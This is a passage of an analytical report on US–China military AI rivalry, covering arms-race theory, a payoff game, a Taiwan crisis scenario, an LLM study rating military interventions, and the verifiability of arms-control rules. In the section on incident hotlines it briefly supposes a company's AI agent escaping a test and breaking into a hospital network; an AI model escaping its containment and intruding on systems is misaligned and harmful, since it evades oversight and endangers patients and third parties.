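The evidence that the PLA is drawing lessons from Iran is weaker. General Zhu's article calling for automated decisions and more combat data appeared about six months after American forces began using AI to help plan strikes there. The timing suggests interest, but PLA writers had made similar arguments for years. The war could also make them more cautious, since outdated data apparently contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

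Most drones in the Ukraine war still have human pilots and don't coordinate with one another, as Wang and colleagues note, so the war doesn't show that autonomous swarms work, either. The PLA could more easily copy the way Ukrainian units try a cheap device, find out within days whether it works and pass the answer on. The Chinese brigades have begun trying such devices, but analysts told The Star that duplicated efforts could slow their progress. Some duplication is useful while nobody knows the best defence against drones, but it becomes wasteful if one brigade finds an answer and the others don't hear about it.

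## Whether the two countries are in an arms race

American politicians often say that the United States is in an AI race with China. By one standard academic test, the two countries weren't in an arms race in 2025, because American military spending fell that year. They do compete in military AI, and each runs some programmes in response to the other's. There is much less evidence that China's government is racing to build AI that surpasses humans.

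### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more comparable countries at once, caused by competition between them. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 per cent. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI and found that it did not qualify as an arms race. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the budget and called the contest an "adoption competition".

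Newer spending figures are stronger evidence of an arms race. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control for 2027, nearly twelve times the 2020 figure. Even without the $46 billion that depends on a reconciliation bill, the increase would average about 14 per cent a year. But the 2020 figure covers only research and development, and spending on any new technology grows quickly from a small base.

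Wallace's test also applies to military spending as a whole. China's official budget rose 7.2 per cent in 2025, while American spending fell 7.5 per cent by SIPRI's count. The Trump administration's full request for 2027 would raise American spending by about 41 per cent, far above Wallace's threshold. Congress hasn't approved the request, and Chinese spending would also have to grow at a similar rate for there to be an arms race.

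Some scholars doubt that "arms race" is a useful term. The strategist Colin Gray published a widely used definition in 1971 but later concluded that nobody could define the term usefully, according to War on the Rocks. Every military replaces old equipment with better equipment, so a race can look much like routine modernization. AI makes the problem worse. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that an analyst could count deployed systems, research budgets, factories or business adoption, and choose whichever measure supports a preferred conclusion.

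### Programmes that answer each other

Spending totals don't show why a government built something. Better evidence of a race would be:

- a programme designed to defeat a particular capability of the other side
- a change of plan soon after the rival's move
- a programme that shrinks when the rival's does

Public statements are weaker evidence, because officials who want money have a reason to mention a rival.

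Chips are the best-documented case of action and reaction. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes how American controls "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system" and led officials to prioritise self-sufficiency along the whole supply chain. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. But China's chip programme is older than the controls, and most of the chips will go to civilians.

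There is a more military case under the sea, where China is building sensors to find the American submarines that threaten an invasion fleet.

The American Replicator programme was partly a response to China, mainly to its ability to produce weapons in large numbers. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American government panel, cited China's plans and recommended a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The panel included technology executives who could benefit from the extra spending.

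Other programmes would probably exist without the rival. The Pentagon started Maven to cope with its own drone video. The American LUCAS drone and the new strike drones from China's AVIC both resemble Iran's Shahed, which suggests that both countries borrowed the idea from Iran.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race". Jervis used the term in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to describe how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Glaser explained in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*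 (1997) that this dilemma can lead even states with compatible goals to war.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sea mines around Taiwan would help defend the island but would be of little use for attacking the mainland. American forces could use software that finds mobile missile launchers either to protect Taiwan or to strike China first. Much of the AI that both militaries want could similarly be used to attack or defend.

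Glaser (2004) argued in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* that arming can be a state's best policy even if it provokes a war, and that the dangerous build-ups are those poorly matched to the state's situation. Whether American arming is dangerous in this sense depends largely on what China wants. American weapons could keep the peace if Beijing would invade Taiwan as soon as it expected to win, but they could make war more likely if Beijing mainly fears that Taiwan will become formally independent with American support. Chinese leaders may well have both motives, and outsiders can't tell how much each one matters.

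Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, a bleaker view than Jervis's. If he is right, the United States and China could hardly avoid competing in military AI, but they could still choose which systems to build and how carefully to test them.

### Is China racing in all three contests?

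People use "AI race" for at least three contests. One is over military AI, and another is over commercial AI, meaning products, customers and productivity. A third is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

There is a reasonable case that China is racing in military AI, commercial AI and AGI. The Communist Party has ordered the PLA to adopt AI and set a date for faster progress. In commerce, China has the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy and a $138 billion state venture fund that treats robotics as a key target. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If superhuman AI comes from steadily improving commercial models, Chinese companies could reach it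 even if Beijing had not made it a goal.

The case against an arms race concerns the third contest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas, which Chan identifies as efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

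Chinese companies' lower spending on AI seems to support the view that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies are short of both chips and capital, so low spending doesn't show that they or their government lack the ambition. Beijing's attitude to foreign chips is better evidence. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to turn down useful chips. However, Chinese companies were still buying licensed Nvidia chips in 2026, so the policy was inconsistent.

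Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Events in 2026 have weakened this point too, because both governments have moved to control exports of some AI models. These are still modest steps toward such controls. China's draft rules exempt open-source releases, and a government racing for superintelligence would probably not let its companies publish their best work.

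China could also have a secret AI programme. A programme at the frontier would need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling, and few known Chinese sites are large enough to house one. This makes a large hidden programme less likely, though one could share a commercial data centre.

On this evidence, China is competing hard in military and commercial AI, and some of its companies want to build AGI. There is little evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

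### A game with one rival, and with two

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why a country's number of rivals matters. Each state either builds a dangerous AI weapon or restrains itself, without knowing what the others will do.

| | All others restrain | At least one other builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that all the others show restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as building only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

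Suppose a state has one rival and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the rival will show restraint. The expected value of restraint is 3.2 and that of building is 2.8, so the state shows restraint. If there is also a second rival, which is equally likely to show restraint and decides independently, the chance that both do so is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The expected value of restraint falls to 2.56 and that of building to 2.64, so the state builds, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

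This is a version of what Jervis, following Rousseau, called the Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to chase a rabbit should chase one too. Everyone prefers mutual restraint, and only mistrust prevents it. If the lone builder's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Building is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint, so the state builds even if it is certain that its rival won't.

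Having only one peer therefore helps in the first version, where each government has to trust only one other, but not in the second. A lot depends on whether leaders believe that a sole builder would gain a lasting advantage. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" fits the second version. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader discovers. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI released o1.

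The danger of losing control of a very capable AI also lowers the value of winning. If a state valued building alone at 5 but saw a one-in-four chance of ending up with 0, the expected value of building alone would be 3.75. Mutual restraint would again be the best outcome, though each state would still have to trust the other.

The result is sensitive to the fear of being exploited, which Jervis thought was the main driver of the security dilemma. If a country that holds back while its rival builds loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the trust required for restraint rises from 2/3 to 6/7. Trust of 0.8 is then too low, even with a single rival.

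The game leaves out the fact that states make such choices repeatedly. Jervis argued that cooperation can make sense even in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the game repeats indefinitely. Rivals' choices are also rarely independent. If Russia built only when China did, adding Russia would barely change the odds. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticises Prisoner's Dilemma models for leaving out the option of using the weapons, and offers a model in which weapons also accumulate over time. Both countries already build many kinds of military AI, so the game fits a choice about one system, such as swarms that select their own targets, better than a choice about AI in general.

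### Why each side tends to assume the worst

Military AI is harder to observe than missile silos, because satellite images can't show whether a data centre is doing commercial or military work. Military-civil fusion gives American officials a reason to see any Chinese laboratory as a possible PLA supplier. Chinese analysts can reason the same way about the United States, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Each side can therefore mistake the other's commercial investment for a military build-up. American chip controls have a similar effect, because Washington justifies them by military risk but they also restrict chip supplies to Chinese companies that make ordinary products.

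Both militaries also keep their most sensitive AI programmes secret, which makes these guesses less reliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides could judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Planners usually respond to uncertainty by preparing for a bad case. This is sensible for one country, but when two do it, each can keep prompting the other to build more. Suppose each country has 1,000 attack drones and wants only a margin for error, so it tries to own 50 per cent more than it sees on the other side, in case it has missed some. The first builds up to 1,500, the second responds by building up to 2,250, and the first then builds up to 3,375.

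A country doesn't have to respond so quickly if it would remain secure even after misjudging its rival. Jervis gives the example of the hydrogen bomb debate, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the American lead was large enough to withstand a Soviet breakthrough. The American lead in compute could provide a similar margin today, at least for frontier AI. That lead provides less of a margin in cheap drones, where China's factories give it the advantage.

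### A Taiwan crisis with AI advisers on both sides

Suppose both militaries rely on decision-support systems when China starts a large exercise near Taiwan:

1. American commanders spread their aircraft over more airfields, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all.
2. Chinese software flags this as possible preparation for a strike and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases.
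3. American software detects the launchers, adds them to a target list and warns that it will lose track of them within hours.
4. Commanders on both sides now have a reason to strike before they lose the chance.

Each of the first three moves is defensive. The same sequence could happen without AI, but faster software would leave leaders less time to ask what the other side meant. Scharre compares this danger to "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes prices suddenly plunge. Nobody has the authority to halt two armies the way financial regulators can halt trading.

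The PLA's slow chain of command might give leaders more time to stop a clash from becoming a war. An army whose officers need permission to shoot is less likely to start a war by accident. That protection would weaken if the PLA let software or junior officers decide when to shoot so that it could keep up with American forces.

Little public evidence shows how language models would advise a leader in such a crisis. In one of the larger tests, *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked an OpenAI model to score proposed military interventions from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). He used 640 versions of five scenarios and ran each 100 times. The average score was 30 in the scenario that put the model in the position of a country claiming a self-governing island, and 43 in the one that asked it to defend such an island.

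High public support and a high chance of victory raised the scores most. In the scenario about seizing the island, changing the chance of victory from at most 30 per cent to at least 70 per cent added 20 points. This is worrying for an army with a false-reporting problem, because inflated readiness reports could make victory look more likely than it is. But the result is weak evidence about any particular system in use now, because the models dated from 2024 and average scores on the same kinds of questions ranged from 2 to 39 across models.

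Rendall and colleagues also discuss preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to become much stronger. They see reasons to doubt that either country would do this over AI, since both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. For Taiwan, the ambiguity alone seems dangerous, because leaders could act on a mistaken belief about which side AI favoured.

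### How smaller wars feed the rivalry

Wars in which China and the United States don't fight each other can still intensify their competition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how smaller wars can pull great powers in on opposite sides, damage trust and alliances, or serve as testing grounds for AI weapons.

The evidence is strongest that current wars serve as testing grounds for military AI. Ukraine's software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russia's drones. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons. They are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have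 helped defenders in Ukraine, for example, and weapons that favour the defender tend to reduce the pressure to strike first.

The risk of direct escalation can be estimated by multiplying the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that nobody manages to calm it down. Hypothetical numbers illustrate why the last chance matters most. If great powers take opposite sides in half of all small wars, one in ten of those wars escalates, and diplomats defuse 95 per cent of the escalations, the risk is 1 in 400 for each small war. If AI-generated disinformation reduced the diplomats' success rate to 90 per cent, the risk would double.

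The South China Sea is the most obvious place for this to happen, because an attack on a Philippine ship could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. But dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked, and they accept that the added risk from AI could be small.

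### Race talk and safety rules

Many American politicians and companies use the race with China as an argument against regulating AI. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the ban would help the United States compete. Defense Secretary Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to weapons. According to the Kroc Institute, he promised in his January 2026 strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They think such talk could help create the race it describes, because each country treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

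Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the case for dropping safety rules depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. He rejects all three. As evidence that a lead does not last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

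The first assumption looks weak, but a short lead can still be useful, especially in cyber operations, where a few months could be enough to find and exploit many flaws. Abiri's argument that good rules can help innovation relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI. Some safety tests surely delay releases, and that delay has to be weighed against the accidents the tests prevent, separately for each rule.

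China's policy casts doubt on the claim that regulating AI means losing the race. According to American Affairs, China actively regulates algorithms while subsidising data centres and other infrastructure, and the United States does almost the reverse. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones under those rules. But many of the rules concern political content, so China's experience doesn't show how much strict safety testing would slow labs down.

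Militaries can also skip safety tests without a foreign rival. Because of schedule pressure, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem while developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19 Americans. Scharre uses the case to warn about AI, since believing that China is about to get ahead would add to existing pressures.

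A more thoughtful argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The administration's order restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026 complicates their criticism, because it showed that officials would hold back leading American models when they saw a security risk. But the officials' stated worry was misuse by foreign intelligence services, which is a different problem from an AI that its own developers can't control.

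## International rules and what could be verified

China and the United States both say that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has accepted a binding limit specific to any other military use of AI, and outsiders couldn't check whether either is keeping the nuclear promise. In a simple game-theory model of an arms race between two states, each holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will too. An agreement that nobody can check may not create that much confidence.

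### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met only once during Biden's term, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

After the two presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments published statements affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment was new for China, while the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022. It covers the decision itself but not the software that might influence it, such as a program used to judge whether enemy missiles are on the way.

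Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Xi mentioned AI as a possible field for cooperation, but the meeting's results concerned trade. They met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They also planned a fourth meeting that year, in Miami in December.

The clearest result on AI came from Washington, where the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a Taiwan crisis, that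 memorandum could matter more than the AI channel because it would connect military commanders.

Economic officials seem to be mainly responsible for the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the American who speaks for the dialogue most often. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". According to the same article, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

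On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If a general ordered an attack on a port and 200 drones then chose their own targets inside it, the attack would satisfy the second statement, because a person launched it, but probably not the first.

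The official Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, so it doesn't confirm Bessent's version, but governments often leave things out of these summaries and he may have described the conversation accurately. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

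### Declarations and votes

Under Biden, the United States tried to shape the rules without a treaty. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks governments to review whether their systems are legal, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version that November dropped this.

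The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. None of the texts in this table is legally binding. UN votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to action, The Hague summit | February 2023 | about 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration | November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
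| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit | September 2024 | about 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, committee vote | November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | Abstained |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña summit | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

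China endorsed only the first and least specific summit text. The Seoul blueprint called for human control of nuclear weapons, but Xi agreed to that with Biden two months later, so that clause probably wasn't China's main objection. China may prefer to negotiate at the UN or directly with Washington, where it has more control over the wording.

The American position has changed more. In 2023 the United States voted for the UN resolution, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In December 2024 it supported another, which passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York the following May. By late 2025 it was voting against such resolutions. The United States used to favor voluntary rules over a treaty, but the Trump administration has rejected some of the voluntary rules as well.

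### The weapons China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it wants to ban some autonomous weapons. Its papers for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, divide them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" types. The unacceptable type has five characteristics:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
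- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

In the papers, China's definition seems to cover only weapons with all five traits: they are lethal, act without human intervention, cannot be stopped, are indiscriminate and evolve. A drone that circles for two hours, looks for radar trucks and attacks one without human approval has the first two. But it can be stopped if it has an abort command, it isn't indiscriminate if its software recognises only radars, and it doesn't evolve if its developers froze the software before launch. China's definition would therefore allow a weapon that most diplomats would call autonomous.

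Critics say China's proposal would ban almost nothing. Few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that attacked anything, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In 2018 China also proposed banning only the use of such weapons, which would have left it free to develop and build them.

The "acceptable" category is stricter than critics usually acknowledge, because it requires that weapons stay under human control, that a person be able to suspend them at any time, and that they comply with the law of war. A drone can't receive an order to stop if the enemy has jammed its radio link. If China took "at any time" literally, it couldn't send autonomous drones where it expected heavy jamming, which is where it would need their autonomy most. The papers don't specify whether China reads its rule that strictly, or how much human control is enough.

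China says it would support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe. It gives up little by saying so while other countries block the treaty. The position could also reflect real concern among Chinese officials about weapons they can't control, since the party dislikes losing control. The papers are consistent with either explanation.

### Why the United States refuses binding limits

American officials argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever the weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and senior review for some systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

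A badly drafted ban could also cover useful defences. The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode that can shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, who would often be too slow. More accurate weapons might also spare civilians. And many Americans expect that their courts, press and Congress would expose cheating by the Pentagon, but that nobody would expose cheating by the PLA.

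The argument from existing law is only partly convincing. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks but doesn't specify how many tests a target-recognition system needs, or who is responsible when an attack by properly tested software kills the wrong people. The Minab school strike also shows that human involvement doesn't guarantee a lawful result. The worry that only one side would comply is stronger, because it would remain even if the rules were perfectly written.

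Trump's objection extends beyond rules on weapons. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### How the 2026 review conference ended

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their expert group adopted a report in September 2026, and their review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

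A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the wording:

1. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
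3. On Friday, a draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said that it would be binding.
5. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

Løvold supports a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. But the outcome isn't in dispute, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from the United States and Russia. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the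 Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Neither account names China among the states that blocked the text. Under a consensus rule, China could let other states block it, so its silence doesn't show that it would have signed a strict protocol.

### Appeals from Zhuhai and London

On 6 December 2026 the PLA Air Force held a seminar in Zhuhai for representatives of more than 30 countries. A Chinese air force official called for "coordination on rules" and an open, multilateral platform for cooperation on unmanned technology, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). The official did not name any weapon that China would give up. The seminar also showcased unmanned products and took place on the eve of an air show where China promotes arms exports, so some guests were probably potential customers.

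On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes China, the United States and Russia. But it works by consensus, so the compact could lose its substance, much as the CCW mandate did.

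### Rules without the two largest powers

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so one without China and the United States would not restrict the two countries with the most to spend on military AI. Other states that feared either of them would also have a reason to leave the treaty or not to join.

Supporters of a treaty reply that norms can form among other countries first. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. These states could avoid a veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Although China, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared and most producers stopped making them. The United States also limited its own use of them outside Korea in 2014 and again in 2022.

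The landmine ban worked while most members thought they could do without mines, but it weakened when some of them came to expect an invasion. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to send Ukraine some, and five European countries near Russia had left the treaty by early 2026.

The same pattern would probably apply to AI. A norm against autonomous weapons that target people has the best chance, because in a war over Taiwan, China and the United States would mainly want to hit each other's ships, aircraft and missiles. Other countries could influence both by refusing to buy certain Chinese drones or to let American forces operate certain systems from their bases. Such a norm would have little effect on software that finds submarines.

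### Keeping people in control of nuclear launch

An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is the easiest to reach, partly because neither leader has much reason to break it. A president who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up personal power over the most important decision in government, and Xi in particular seems unlikely to do that.

A rule requiring human control over launch decisions is almost impossible to verify. An inspector could read launch regulations, interview officers or watch a drill, but no government would let a rival inspect its actual launch system, because knowing how it works would help the rival disrupt it. A state could also evade the rule by keeping an officer at the console who approves whatever the software recommends.

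In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A rule that requires only a human decision would allow a system that told the officer only that an attack was under way, without the number of missiles. A better rule would also require a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm the warning, though a foreign inspector couldn't easily check compliance with either rule.

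Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to automate launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if the leadership had died, as a precedent, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China, with its smaller nuclear force, could have this motive if its leaders came to fear that American AI could find their mobile launchers. That fear would threaten the agreement more than a lack of inspections would.

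### Incident hotlines

Each government can test a hotline by calling it. If the two sides wanted an inspector, one could check how quickly officers answered monthly test calls and compare the log of alerts with incidents that later became public.

A state can easily cheat on incident reporting by saying nothing, reporting late, leaving out the important part or blaming an unknown hacker. The other side may never learn of an incident, so it can't count how many went unreported.

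After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in China who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. These failures had little to do with equipment. Chinese officials may want to know what the leadership thinks before they answer a call, and a new hotline wouldn't change that.

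Public statements about the new AI channel don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, Washington would want to know within minutes that this wasn't a PLA attack. But the company might not tell Beijing for days, and Beijing might hesitate to admit what had happened. The two sides could agree in advance on a few events that always require a call, such as an agent operating in the other country's networks or a military drone losing its link near the other's forces.

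A hotline is worth having even if both sides sometimes misuse it, because it costs little to run and giving a false explanation over it is risky if the other side can check the facts later.

### Common testing standards

Governments could agree that every AI system that helps choose targets must pass certain tests before a military unit receives it. An inspector could read the test plan, watch a trial and ask for the results. For a general language model, both countries could run the same questions and compare the answers.

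Verifying a low error rate takes many trials. Suppose the standard allows software to mistake a civilian vehicle for a missile launcher at most once in 1,000 trials. To be 95 per cent confident that the software meets it, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. If an inspector watched 100 perfect trials, the real error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30 times the limit. Simulation can easily provide thousands of trials, but the inspector would have to trust a simulator built by the inspected state.

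A state could cheat by showing inspectors one version of the software and giving its units another, or by training the software on the test. Even an honest state has reason to withhold its test results, because a rival would learn from them which decoys work.

A modest agreement therefore seems more likely to succeed. The two militaries could publish how they test, as the Pentagon partly does, and share lessons from accidents without sharing data. Each side benefits if the other's weapons don't attack the wrong target, so they could exchange safety methods even without inspections.

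### Limits on classes of weapon

Arms control has worked best with weapons that are large, expensive and few. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could check a missile's serial number against a list and count the missile's warheads. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

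Limits on military AI are hard to verify mainly because software can be changed after an inspection. If a treaty allowed attack drones only when a person approves each strike, an inspector could examine 1,000 drones at a base and find that all of them require approval. A week later, their owner could install new software that lets them all strike without it. The drones would look the same, and satellite images would show no change.

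Factory capacity would be hard to verify too. A state with production lines like those AVIC has planned for cheap strike drones could honestly declare its normal output, then make up to ten times that number in a crisis. To measure its true capacity, inspectors would also have to visit plants that make motors, batteries and cameras for civilian customers.

Some physical features are still worth checking. A drone without a radio receiver can't be called off after launch. Size, range and payload are visible too, so a limit on large armed undersea vehicles is more practical than one on quadcopters. The ICRC favours banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest by target, duration and area. Inspectors couldn't verify compliance with all of these rules before a war, but wreckage and captured drones would provide some evidence during one.

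The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after the fact in 2013:

1. Each weapon system records who approved an attack and what that person saw.
2. The state keeps the record secret, but computes a short code from it, called a hash, and deposits the hash with an international body. Anyone who later changed the record would get a different hash.
3. If a suspicious attack occurs, inspectors ask for that one record and check it against the hash.

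The method protects secrets well, because a hash reveals nothing useful about the record. But it proves only that the state didn't change the record later. A state could still record a fake approval or leave some weapons out of the system. The method would therefore be more useful for showing that a particular strike had human approval than for showing that no unapproved strike ever happened.

### Open-weight models and fused supply chains

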